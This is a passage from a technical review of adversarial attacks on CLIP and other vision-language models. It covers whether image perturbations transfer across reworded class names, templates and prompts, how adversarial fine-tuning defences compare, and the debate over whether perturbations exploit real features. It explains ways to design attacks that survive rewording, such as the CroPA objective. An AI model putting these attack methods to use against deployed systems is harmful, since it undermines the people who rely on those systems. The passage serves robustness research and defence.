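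The low figure for WCA is less relevant to Fort's question, because WCA crops the image as well as changing the text. Both CuPL and WCA use generated descriptions, so the drop from 100% to 64.8% with CuPL reflects the change of text, and the further drop to 28.6% with WCA mostly reflects the crops.

Perturbations are probably sensitive to cropping. In the master-image study, the researchers blurred one 75-by-75-pixel square at a time, about 5% of each 336-by-336 image. Blurring any square lowered a master image's similarity with its captions by 0.1 to 0.2. For real paintings, the changes were smaller and depended on which part was blurred. The signal in a master image is spread over the whole picture and works only when the parts are together. If the perturbations in the 2026 comparison are similar, a crop would remove much of their effect. That would explain the score rising for about 50%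 of the images, but not for 71.4%.

Fort saw less transfer to long descriptions than to synonyms, and the effect on the score was also weaker with descriptions in the 2026 experiment. The 2026 result is in one way more surprising, because its generated descriptions normally include the class name, while Fort's left it out. But that experiment covered six kinds of animal and used an untargeted attack, so it does not provide the number missing from Fort's comparison.

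### Attacking with one template and classifying with another

Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested rewording more directly in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*. They computed perturbations with one template, then had CLIP classify the same perturbed images with another and counted the wrong answers. They used six templates, including the bare class name and a string of random letters followed by the class name, and averaged the results over 11 datasets.

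The table gives CLIP's accuracy on the attacked images for four of the templates. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

| Template for classifying | Attack: bare name | Attack: "a photo of a" | Attack: "an image of a" | Attack: random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare name | 9.97% | 10.47% | 10.53% | 12.18% |
| "a photo of a" | 11.32% | 10.40% | 10.59% | 13.61% |
| "an image of a" | 11.16% | 10.47% | 10.42% | 13.40% |
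| Random letters | 9.52% | 9.72% | 9.73% | 8.53% |

In each of these rows, the attack works best when its template matches the one used for classification. Li and colleagues stress this sensitivity and advise anyone testing a model's robustness to attack it with the template the model will use in practice.

On unaltered images, accuracy with ordinary templates is about 33%. When the classifier uses "a photo of a", an attack computed with the same template lowers accuracy by about 22.6 percentage points, and one computed with "an image of a" lowers it by 22.4. Even an attack computed with random letters lowers it by 19.4 points, or 86% of the full effect. In these measurements, perturbations survive the change from "photo" to "image" almost perfectly, although Zhang and colleagues give this exact change as an example of rewording that perturbations fail to survive.

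The encoder in this test was not the original CLIP. Li and colleagues call it only "pre-trained", but its accuracies match those they report elsewhere for an encoder already trained to resist attacks, at a budget of 4/255. The original CLIP would have scored close to zero in every cell, leaving no differences to compare. It is unclear which way the choice of encoder biases the result. Training of this kind leaves the attacker with smaller margins, which should make transfer harder, but it may also force the attacker to use patterns that resemble real features of other classes, which should transfer more easily.

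The class name stays the same, so this is the mildest form of relabelling. The test also counts any wrong answer as a success for the attack. If CLIP wrongly labels an image a dog with one template and a fox with another, both count as errors, although by Fort's standard the perturbation has not transferred.

Li and colleagues also replaced the words around the class name with 16 vectors trained to make CLIP more robust. These vectors need not correspond to any words, and for ImageNet the nearest entries in CLIP's vocabulary include "dent", "daisies" and "hashtags". The researchers tried two versions, one with the same vectors for all classes and one with a separate set for each class.

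| Learned text | Unaltered images | Attack with the learned text | Strongest attack with the six other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same vectors for all classes | 54.95% | 24.76% | 35.26% |
| Separate vectors for each class | 59.43% | 27.05% | 42.04% |

The wording of the attack matters a great deal here. The best ordinary template does about 65% as much damage as a matched attack when the vectors are shared, and about 54% when they are separate. Separate vectors can change the differences between the classes as well as the wording they share, and a perturbation computed with ordinary words loses more of its effect against them.

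Together, the two tables suggest a gradual decline in the attack's effect. Changing "photo" to "image" barely reduces it, adding meaningless words around the name reduces it a little, and using an optimised text reduces it by a third or more. This would be expected if transfer depends on the angle between the old and new difference vectors. But part of the decline in the second table may have another cause, because its vectors came from training against attacks.

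### Changing the question in models that generate text

Models that answer questions about pictures raise a similar problem, because an attacker who wants a particular answer does not know what users will ask. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, tried to make models answer "unknown" to any question. They tested BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and an open version of Flamingo, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer matched the target text exactly.

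On Flamingo, a perturbation optimised with a single prompt (a question or instruction) succeeded 22% of the time on other prompts. Optimising it with ten prompts raised the success rate to 62%, and using more than ten added little.

Luo and colleagues then made the prompts themselves work against the attack. Their method, CroPA (Cross-Prompt Attack), adds a small adjustment δₜ to the embedding of each prompt, alongside the perturbation δᵥ of the image. For a target answer T, the two pull in opposite directions:

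min over δᵥ, max over δₜ, of L( f(x + δᵥ, t + δₜ), T )

The model is f, and the loss L is low when its answer is the target T. The attacker adjusts the image to make T more likely and the prompts to make it less likely, so the image has to work for prompts harder than any on the attacker's list. The attacker then discards the adjusted prompts and tests the image with ordinary ones. With ten prompts, this method raised the success rate to 74%.

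| Task on Flamingo | One prompt | Ten prompts | CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 24% | 67% | 92% |
| Questions about the particular image | 39% | 86% | 98% |
| Naming the main subject | 21% | 64% | 70% |
| Describing the image | 5% | 31% | 34% |
| All tasks | 22% | 62% | 74% |

Success rates depended on the target answer. With CroPA, the rate was 87% for "metaphor" but only 55% for "not sure", although "not sure" is a much more natural reply to a question about a picture.

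This is a different kind of transfer from Fort's. A new prompt for Flamingo changes the task, for example from counting birds to writing a caption, but keeps the target answer word for word, whereas Fort's experiment keeps the task and renames the answer. The low rate for a single prompt therefore does not imply that an image perturbed towards "dog" would rarely be classified as "hound".

The experiment is more useful as a guide to what an attacker could do. An attacker who expects the class names to change can design the attack for several wordings from the start, as the master images do with captions and CroPA does with prompts. Zhang and colleagues do this for CLIP by lowering the image's average similarity with several descriptions of the true class. Measurements of perturbations made for a single wording may therefore underestimate how well an attack designed to survive a change of names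 could do so.

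## Whether adversarial training protects CLIP under new wording

Changing the class names can also test a defence. Someone could train CLIP to resist perturbations with the classes named "cat" and "dog", and an attacker could then compute new perturbations against "kitty" and "hound". If the training made the image encoder less sensitive to small pixel changes, the new names should make little difference. If it only made it harder to move an image's embedding from "cat" towards "dog", the attacker can move the embedding in a slightly different direction.

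The usual defence is adversarial fine-tuning, which trains CLIP further on adversarial examples. At each step, PGD perturbs a batch of training images, and the training then adjusts the image encoder to bring their embeddings closer to a target. The text encoder usually stays frozen. The main choice is the target, which can be the embedding of the class name, of a longer description, or of the image before the attack.

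### Training with class names and training without text

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), the earliest such method for CLIP, uses class names in a template. In the form that Schlarmann and colleagues give, it looks for the encoder that minimises

Σᵢ max over zᵢ of [ −log p(yᵢ | zᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is the true class of training image xᵢ, and zᵢ can be any image within the perturbation budget around xᵢ. The attack chooses zᵢ to minimize the probability of the true class name, and training then raises that probability. The names normally come from ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

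The probability depends on the texts only through the differences between class embeddings, so TeCoA limits how far a perturbation can move an image along those differences. When "hound" and "kitty" replace "dog" and "cat", this directly limits only the change in the new margin that comes from movement along the old difference. With 1,000 names, the differences can span all 512 dimensions of the embedding space, so no direction is entirely unconstrained. But the loss weights each wrong name by its current probability, so a photo of a cat trains the encoder mostly to distinguish it from similar animals and hardly at all from tractors. Protection should be best with the training names, almost as good with close synonyms, and less reliable with names for unfamiliar things.

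Schlarmann and colleagues make a similar objection to TeCoA. They argue that training against a fixed set of texts can badly distort the embeddings with respect to classes outside that set. Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses no text at all. It minimises

Σᵢ max over zᵢ of ‖f(zᵢ) − f₀(xᵢ)‖²

where f is the encoder in training, f₀ is the original CLIP encoder, and both embeddings keep their original length. The attack moves the embedding as far as possible from where CLIP first put the image, and the training brings it back.

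This objective makes a stronger prediction about new names. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if two image embeddings are close, their similarities with any text are close too. They apply this to one image under the old and new encoders, but the proof works for any two embeddings, so one of them can belong to an attacked image:

| s_new(z, t) − s_old(x, t) | ≤ 2 · ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖ / ‖f₀(x)‖

The text t appears only on the left-hand side, so if training made the right-hand side small enough for every image and perturbation, the encoder would be robust under all possible class names.

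The embedding can move very little, though, if the prediction is to be guaranteed. By Xue and colleagues' figures, the embeddings of "cat" and "dog" are 0.42 apart. To guarantee that no perturbation reverses a lead of 0.03 between them, an attack must move the image embedding by no more than 3.6% of its length. This is a worst case, and many images will survive larger movements, but FARE is guaranteed to treat all names equally only to the extent that its loss approaches zero.

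### Robustness on other datasets

Researchers usually test these methods by fine-tuning a model on ImageNet and then attacking it on other datasets, with attacks that use those datasets' class names. Dong and colleagues did this for CLIP ViT-B/32 in their 2026 study of class hierarchies, with an attack budget of 1/255. The averages for the other 14 datasets come from their results.

| Model | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked | 14 others, unaltered | 14 others, attacked |
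|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.1% | 1.5% | 65.3% | 7.6% |
| TeCoA | 58.7% | 41.5% | 52.2% | 38.7% |
| FARE | 57.9% | 29.8% | 59.8% | 38.5% |

Much of TeCoA's protection carries over to names it never trained with, but its lead over FARE is 11.7 points on ImageNet and 0.2 points on other datasets. Both methods were trained on ImageNet photographs, so TeCoA's extra robustness on ImageNet probably comes from the labels. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) reports the same pattern with a stronger attack at 4/255. TeCoA scored 32.8% on ImageNet and FARE scored 20.0%, but on 16 other datasets TeCoA scored 21.8% and FARE 22.4%.

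The labels can help in two ways, and these tests don't separate them. TeCoA may have fitted the exact embedding of "zebra", or it may have learned to distinguish zebras from horses, which would also help under new names for both. A new dataset changes the pictures, classes and names together. Attacking ImageNet photos while using synonyms for the class names would isolate the effect of wording, but none of these comparisons does that.

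Accuracy on unaltered images shows the distortion that Schlarmann and colleagues describe. TeCoA lowers accuracy by less than half a point on ImageNet, but from 52.07% to 26.59% on car models and from 83.84% to 47.27% on dishes. FARE lowers it less, to 45.06% on car models and 67.00% on dishes.

### Several descriptions per class

Zhang and colleagues had found that perturbations aimed at one template often failed to lower an image's similarity with richer descriptions, and concluded that such perturbations make poor training material. Their method, SAFT (semantic-aware adversarial fine-tuning), has a language model answer the question "What does a {label} look like?" several times for each class. The attack then lowers the image's average similarity with K of these descriptions, and the training raises it:

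(1/K) · Σₖ u(z) · v(tₖ)

A language model sometimes writes false descriptions, such as a dog that is a winged mythical creature. SAFT therefore uses CLIP's text encoder to compare each description with the bare class name, and keeps the most similar ones (five in the main experiments). This filter raised average robust accuracy from 33.64% to 35.35%. However, it favours descriptions that CLIP already places near the class name, so it removes some variety along with the mistakes.

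The average hides a limitation. Because the dot product is linear, the average similarity with five descriptions equals the dot product with their average embedding:

(1/K) · Σₖ u(z) · v(tₖ) = u(z) · [ (1/K) · Σₖ v(tₖ) ]

SAFT's attack therefore still targets one vector per class. That vector may represent the class better than a single template does, but a perturbation can lower the average similarity to the class's descriptions while raising the similarity to one of them. A stricter way to train for changes of name would be to attack the wording under which the image is currently hardest to misclassify.

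Zhang and colleagues tested SAFT on 15 datasets with 100 steps of PGD at 1/255. SAFT builds on the loss of TGA-ZSR, the strongest earlier method in their main comparison. TGA-ZSR adds a text-guided attention term so that the model attends to the right parts of an attacked image. PMG-AFT, which they also compared, extends TeCoA with guidance from the original CLIP's outputs. The table gives the averages after fine-tuning on ImageNet and on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of it.

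| Method | Tiny-ImageNet training, unaltered | Tiny-ImageNet training, attacked | ImageNet training, unaltered | ImageNet training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.08% | 26.00% | 53.58% | 31.29% |
| FARE | 58.68% | 17.88% | 58.29% | 30.86% |
| PMG-AFT | 37.42% | 27.54% | 54.99% | 32.78% |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.58% | 31.50% | 62.43% | 28.95% |
| SAFT | 55.27% | 35.35% | 63.14% | 30.82% |

After training on Tiny-ImageNet, SAFT beats TGA-ZSR by 3.85 points, but under AutoAttack the lead shrinks to 1.17 points (30.06% against 28.89%). Zhang and colleagues also trained on ImageNet, but could make only one pass through the data. After that training, PMG-AFT is the most robust, although it does much worse than SAFT on unaltered images. A second version of SAFT, whose descriptions come from a model that also takes sample pictures as input, reaches 31.67% after training on ImageNet, still behind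 PMG-AFT.

The number of descriptions probably doesn't explain the gain either. Zhang and colleagues varied this number, K, from 1 to 10 and measured robust accuracy on several datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. Averaged over these three, TGA-ZSR scores 46.8% and SAFT with five descriptions scores 53.2%. A single description already gives 50.4%, more than half of the improvement. Three descriptions give 44.1%, which is worse than TGA-ZSR, and four, seven and ten descriptions also score below TGA-ZSR. If covering more wordings made the encoder robust, accuracy should rise with K and then level off, but it goes up and down by several points. Zhang and colleagues also chose K = 5 because it did best in this test, and these three datasets count towards the 15-dataset average.

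### Thirteen templates

SAFT's template test comes closer to isolating the effect of wording, because it keeps the pictures and classes fixed. Zhang and colleagues classified the same three datasets with the training template, "This is a photo of a {label}", and with 12 others that neither SAFT nor TGA-ZSR had trained with. The table shows six of the 13 templates. The column before SAFT's gives the share of its ordinary accuracy that TGA-ZSR keeps under attack.

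| Template | TGA-ZSR, unaltered | TGA-ZSR, attacked | Share surviving | SAFT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This is a photo of a {label} | 78.67% | 46.78% | 59% | 53.19% |
| a drawing of a {label} | 78.06% | 46.82% | 60% | 53.32% |
| a tattoo of the {label} | 75.80% | 45.57% | 60% | 52.53% |
| a toy {label} | 75.68% | 45.86% | 61% | 50.62% |
| a photo of my {label} | 74.03% | 44.30% | 60% | 50.18% |
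| a photo of a clean {label} | 74.85% | 43.62% | 58% | 49.99% |

TGA-ZSR was trained with one template, but its robust accuracy stays between 43.6% and 46.8% across all 13 templates. This variation mostly reflects how well each template works on ordinary images. "A photo of my {label}" lowers accuracy by 4.6 points even without an attack, so some loss under attack is unavoidable. With every template, 58% to 61% of the images classified correctly without an attack are still classified correctly under attack, so changing the template barely weakens the protection.

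SAFT is more robust than TGA-ZSR with every template, by between 4.8 and 7.0 points. But its accuracy varies by 3.4 points across the templates, about as much as TGA-ZSR's 3.2, so SAFT's descriptions improved robustness without making it less dependent on the template. This fits poorly with the argument behind SAFT, that training with a fixed template ties the defence to its phrasing.

The result is unsurprising because words that all the class texts share largely cancel out. All 13 templates also keep the class noun. Even an odd photo description like "a tattoo of the dog" contains "dog", so the test can't show what would happen with "hound" or with a description that leaves the noun out.

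Image captions are a harder test because their writers can describe things in any words they choose. Zhang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned encoders on matching images with captions under AutoAttack at 1/255. On Flickr30k, recall when searching for captions was 69.4% for TGA-ZSR and 72.1% for SAFT. Robustness learned from class names does extend to free sentences, but we can't tell how much of it was lost without the corresponding figures for unaltered images.

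### Attacks on parent categories

Dong and colleagues replaced specific class names with broader ones, such as "equine" for both "horse" and "zebra", or "bag" for both "backpack" and "purse". For ImageNet, the broader names come from the WordNet hierarchy. For datasets without such a hierarchy, they had ChatGPT-4o propose one and checked it by hand.

On ImageNet, Dong and colleagues found that encoders fine-tuned with TeCoA, PMG-AFT or FARE had poor robust accuracy when both the attack and the classification used parent names. Perturbations made for the parent names also caused errors with the specific names, and did so more often as the perturbation budget grew. The researchers conclude that robustness learned on specific classes does not generalise to parent classes.

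The table gives their averages under AutoAttack. In the last column, the attacker used parent names when the classifier used specific names, and specific names when the classifier used parent names.

| Model | Names for classifying | Unaltered | Attack with the same names | Attack with the other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | Specific | 52.62% | 37.62% | 46.58% |
| TeCoA | Parent | 61.80% | 47.20% | 55.27% |
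| Hierarchical method | Specific | 62.14% | 42.72% | 63.34% |
| Hierarchical method | Parent | 71.68% | 57.13% | 66.40% |

Under attack, TeCoA keeps 71% of its ordinary accuracy with specific names and 76% with parent names such as "equine", so in these averages its protection carries over. The parent-name figure may be higher because broader categories are easier to tell apart. TeCoA's protection can fairly be called "poor" compared with the hierarchical method, which keeps 80% with parent names and starts from a higher accuracy.

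The last column shows how well the perturbations survive a change of names. An attack with specific names lowers TeCoA's accuracy on those names by 15.0 points, and an attack with parent names lowers it by 6.0, or 40% as much. When TeCoA is tested on parent names instead, an attack with specific names has 45% of the effect of one with parent names. In Li and colleagues' template test, on a similarly hardened encoder, an attack computed with random letters around the class name kept 86% of its effect. Switching between specific and parent names evidently weakens an attack more than rewording the template does, although the two tests used different datasets and attacks.

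CLIP embeds "equine" and "zebra" as two separate texts and does not enforce the rule that every zebra is an equine. A perturbation can therefore put "bag" ahead of "equine" in one list of class names while "zebra" still leads in the other. If CLIP followed the rule, one would expect perturbations made for parent classes to transfer better than they do, because an image that no longer counts as an equine should not count as a zebra either. An attack that turns a zebra into a horse, by contrast, leaves "equine" correct.

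The hierarchical method trains at every level of a tree of classes. For each class, it follows the path up the tree, for example from "wolf" to "canine" to "carnivore", and computes one perturbation that raises the classification loss at all levels, with more weight on the specific ones. To represent the levels, it maps CLIP's embeddings into a hyperbolic space, a curved space in which general concepts can lie near the centre and specific ones towards the edge. No photograph shows a canine in general, so the method represents "canine" by averaging the embeddings of wolves and dogs.

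Attacking all levels during training gave 42.72% robust accuracy with specific names, compared with 40.23% when the training attack used only specific names. Dong and colleagues also tried parent categories without the hyperbolic space. This raised robustness from 47.20% to 55.38% with parent names, but only from 37.62% to 38.16% with specific names. Protection against attacks on parent names therefore does little by itself to improve robustness with specific names.

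The gain can't be credited to the image encoder alone, because the method also trains the last layer of the text encoder, which changes the class names' embeddings. The accuracy figures also call for caution, because accuracy on specific names is slightly higher on images attacked with parent names (63.34%) than on unaltered images (62.14%). Either the perturbations happened to help, or the two figures measure slightly different things.

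### Captions and reworded prompts

Waseda and colleagues trained with full captions instead of class names. A vision-language model described each ImageNet picture in about 50 words, roughly the most that CLIP's text encoder accepts. Their method, QT-AFT (quality text-guided adversarial fine-tuning), adds FARE's embedding distance to CLIP's contrastive loss, so the attack moves an image away from both its original embedding and its caption.

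To motivate this, they measured how attacks with different targets change CLIP's similarities, on 10,000 ImageNet pictures.

| Attack aimed at | Similarity to original image | Similarity to class label | Similarity to caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| Class label (as in TeCoA) | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| Caption | 0.576 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Original image (as in FARE) | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
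| Original image and caption (QT-AFT) | 0.370 | 0.171 | 0.091 |

The attack on the label lowers the similarity with the caption by 0.110, about half the 0.213 drop from attacking the caption directly. Attacking the caption likewise has about half the effect on the label that attacking the label does. The attack that uses no text has about 70% of the direct attack's effect on both. So a perturbation aimed at a short name also reduces, on average, the match with a detailed description, but the attack without text transfers better than an attack aimed at a different text. As with Zhang and colleagues' similarity scores, a drop in similarity does not show that CLIP's choice of class changed.

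When fine-tuned and attacked at 4/255, QT-AFT reached 25.8% robust accuracy on the 16 datasets other than ImageNet, compared with 23.6% for PMG-AFT, 22.4% for FARE and 10.3% for TGA-ZSR, the runner-up in SAFT's main test. When Waseda and colleagues replaced QT-AFT's captions with class labels, robust accuracy fell to 23.3% on those datasets but rose from 19.6% to 26.9% on ImageNet. This is better evidence than the comparison of TeCoA with FARE, because only the text part of the objective changed. Compared with captions, labels made the model more robust on the classes they name but less robust on other datasets.

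Waseda and colleagues then removed parts of the captions to see which words matter.

| Text used in training | Average robust accuracy, 16 datasets |
|---|---|
| Full captions | 25.8% |
| Nouns only | 25.6% |
| Captions without function words | 24.9% |
| Captions without adjectives and adverbs | 24.3% |
| Captions with the words shuffled | 24.0% |
| Captions without nouns | 23.2% |

They stress the value of adjectives, adverbs and word order, but a bare list of nouns does almost as well as the full caption. The average varied by about a point between training runs in SAFT's main test, so most of the differences here are too small to interpret. The safest conclusion is that naming many things in a picture helps more than naming its class alone.

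The exception is a dataset of textures, whose class names are adjectives. There, removing the nouns from the captions raised robust accuracy from 14.6% to 20.8%. Training against descriptive words may protect descriptive class names in particular, but this is a single dataset, and removing the adjectives lowered robust accuracy on it by only about two points.

The advantage also depends on the model. With the larger ViT-L/14, QT-AFT averaged 24.66% on 12 datasets, slightly below TeCoA's 24.95% and FARE's 25.53%. The deficit comes from the two-class tumour dataset, where FARE's score of 48.0% is no better than guessing. Without that dataset, QT-AFT leads FARE by less than a percentage point.

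Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, fine-tune on a million web images and their accompanying texts instead of ImageNet, using CLIP's contrastive loss. The attack perturbs all the images in a batch together, so that each matches its own text less well than it matches the other texts in the batch. They report better robustness than earlier fine-tuning methods on 14 classification datasets. Training uses no fixed list of class names, so the encoder has none to fit.

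*Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2025) does use reworded prompts, which it calls synonymous prompts. Each class gets 20 rewordings, such as "This is a picture of" and "This photo shows", and 20 negations, such as "This is not a photo of". The text embeddings of a class's rewordings form a cluster, and the main directions in which the cluster extends define a small subspace. Training aligns this subspace with the subspace of an image and its edited copies, so that the image should match wordings between and beyond the 20.

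However, the synonyms reword only the template, so "lion" remains "lion" in all of them. The ablations don't isolate the effect of these rewordings either. Increasing their number from 5 to 50 raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 40.89% to 42.32%, but the number of edited image copies rose at the same time. Adding the negations raised robust accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the rest of the method.

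### Larger budgets and ordinary accuracy

A larger perturbation budget weakens these defences far more than a new prompt template does. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with each method at a budget of 1/255, then attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at budgets of up to 4/255.

| Budget of the attack | TeCoA | FARE | Subspace method | Hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38.91% | 37.93% | 43.88% | 44.34% |
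| 2/255 | 25.43% | 24.87% | 26.70% | 27.19% |
| 3/255 | 14.72% | 13.37% | 15.83% | 16.05% |
| 4/255 | 8.38% | 7.74% | 9.51% | 9.92% |

The methods differ by 6.4 points at 1/255 and by 2.2 at 4/255. SAFT, trained on Tiny-ImageNet, falls from 35.35% at 1/255 to 8.65% at 4/255, and TGA-ZSR falls from 31.50% to 7.13%. The choice of texts has at most a small effect compared with letting the attack change each pixel value by three more brightness levels.

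Fine-tuning at the larger budget recovers part of the loss but lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the hierarchical method trained at 4/255 reaches 19.04% under PGD at that budget, but its accuracy on unaltered images is 38.75%, compared with 62.14% after training at 1/255 and 64.90% for the original CLIP. TeCoA reaches 37.67% on unaltered images and FARE 37.95%, so FARE, which uses no class names, loses most of its advantage in ordinary accuracy at this budget. QT-AFT scores much higher at 4/255, with 51.6% on unaltered images and 25.8% under attack, but these results come from ViT-B/16, a version of CLIP that cuts images into smaller squares, and from a different training schedule. FARE also does far better in that setting, with 50.3% and 22.4%.

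## What transfer across names says about the features CLIP uses

Fort concluded that an adversarial image "actually looks like the adversarial class to the model". In his closing example, CLIP also classifies a picture of a cat, perturbed towards "jet", as a "plane" and even as a "vehicle that flies in the air".

Transfer across names tests only part of this conclusion. It is evidence against a quirk of the word "jet", but it can't rule out a quirk of the image encoder, because the perturbed cat image keeps the same embedding whatever class names the user writes. Suppose the error comes from a pixel pattern that appears in no photo of an aircraft but happens to push this encoder's embeddings towards aircraft words. The embedding would still lie near "plane", and the error would survive the renaming.

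Ruling that out requires evidence about the images, much of which comes from research on ordinary classifiers. Researchers disagree about what a perturbation changes in these classifiers. It could change patterns that really predict the class, quirks of a single network, shortcuts learned through one training method, or overlaps between features inside the network.

### Real features that people cannot see

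Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that perturbations change patterns that do predict the class. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

where E is the average over ordinary images. The feature then tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if this remains true after an attacker has made the most harmful allowed change δ to every image:

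E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse it within the perturbation budget. A faint texture in an animal's fur could be one. Training for accuracy doesn't distinguish non-robust features from robust ones, so a classifier ends up using both.

The main evidence is an experiment with a training set that looks completely mislabelled.

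1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, pick a target class and add a small perturbation that makes the classifier choose it.
3. Give the perturbed image the target's label. A picture of a dog that the classifier takes for a cat is now labelled "cat".
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

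Ilyas and colleagues chose the target labels either at random or by a fixed rule. Random labels are almost unrelated to what the pictures visibly show, while a fixed rule makes the visible content misleading. For example, every dog might be labeled "cat", so a classifier that learned only what people can see would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. Restricted ImageNet, in the last column, is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

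| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, targets by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new classifier could only have learned from the perturbations how to recognise real cats, so the perturbations must contain something that real photos of cats also contain.

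The perturbations also carry faint traces of robust features, which explain part of the result with random targets. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that these traces account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. This explanation applies less to the fixed-rule version, because the strong robust features in each picture there point to the wrong answer.

Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples made against one network often fool others, since networks trained on similar data would pick up similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on images perturbed against a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that had learned most from these images.

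### Perturbations that carry no such features

Whether a perturbation contains features of the target depends on how the attacker searches for it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, attacked a network f on CIFAR-10 by lowering

L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true class)

L is the classification loss, and f₁ to f₁₀ are ten more networks of the same type, trained from different random initializations. The perturbation has to fool f while the other ten still classify the image correctly, so the attack avoids any pattern that all the networks treat as evidence for the target class.

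The table gives results for a budget of 8/255. For the last row, Nakkiran repeated the mislabelled-training experiment with a fixed rule.

| Measurement | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network chooses the target | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Newly trained network chooses the target | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on real images after training on the perturbed ones | 23.7% | 2.5% |

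The network trained on Nakkiran's images learned the visible content instead. Its accuracy was 75.9% measured against the shifted labels, so it had learned to give dogs the same wrong label they had in training.

Nakkiran also built a task with no subtle features to find. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But when he trained a ResNet18 until it also fitted the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to reverse almost every answer.

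Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that the perturbations that fail to transfer are the same ones that a new network learns nothing from, which strengthens the link between transfer and real features. Nakkiran accepts that standard PGD finds features, but argues that other kinds of error are abundant too.

The same trick should work on CLIP's class names. An attacker could raise the margin of "dog" over "cat" while holding the margin of "hound" over "kitty" fixed, by shifting the embedding at right angles to the second difference vector. If ρ is the cosine between the two difference vectors, a shift of a given length then gains

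√(1 − ρ²)

of the margin that a direct attack would gain. This is 80% for ρ = 0.6 and 44% for ρ = 0.9. Provided the image encoder can produce such a shift, errors that depend on the exact name should be easy to make for many pairs of synonyms. They wouldn't refute Fort, who was describing what ordinary gradient steps find. But his phrase "brittle quirk of the model" needs the same qualification as the debate about features, since the answer depends on the attack.

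### Features that help only one training method

A pattern that captures something real about dogs should help a network recognise them however the network learns. To test this idea, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, altered an unrelated image until a classifier's internal vector for it matched the vector for a given training photo. Using an ordinary classifier gives an image that looks nothing like the photo and contains mostly non-robust features, while using an adversarially trained one gives an image that resembles the photo and contains mostly robust features.

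They then trained networks on these images with four methods:

- supervised learning, which uses the labels
- SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches two edited copies of the same image
- MAE, which fills in hidden parts of an image
- DDPM, a diffusion model, which removes noise from images

After each method, Li and colleagues used a simple linear classifier to measure how much the network had learned. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches with ordinary photos, so a score of 1 means nothing useful is missing.

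On CIFAR-10, the images with robust features scored at least 0.791 with every method, while those with non-robust features scored 0.433 with SimCLR and 0.307 with the worst method. On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust images scored 0.645 with supervised learning but less than 0.15 with SimCLR and with DDPM. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive network with the same architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

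A defender of Ilyas and colleagues can answer that a pattern predicts the class if a classifier can use it to recognise unaltered photos, whether or not other methods learn it. A method can also miss a predictive pattern because of how it is trained. SimCLR, for example, heavily crops and recolours its training images, which may destroy faint textures before the network can learn them.

It isn't clear which side of this divide CLIP falls on. Like SimCLR, it is trained with a contrastive loss, but unlike SimCLR, it learns from captions. These often name the object in the picture, and in that respect CLIP's training is closer to supervised learning. The SimCLR results therefore can't show whether CLIP's non-robust features would help a supervised classifier.

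### Interference between features

A network can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i in an image and vᵢ its direction, with length one, the network's internal vector is h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ. Reading off feature j then gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),  with i running over all the other features

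Interference is the total that other active features add to a feature's reading because they overlap with it. It stays small in an ordinary photo because few features are active. An attacker can increase it by slightly activating many features that overlap with the target, even if they are unrelated to it in meaning. For example, with invented numbers, 200 features that each have a strength of 0.05 and an overlap of 0.1 with "dog" add 1.0 to the "dog" reading, as much as one fully active feature.

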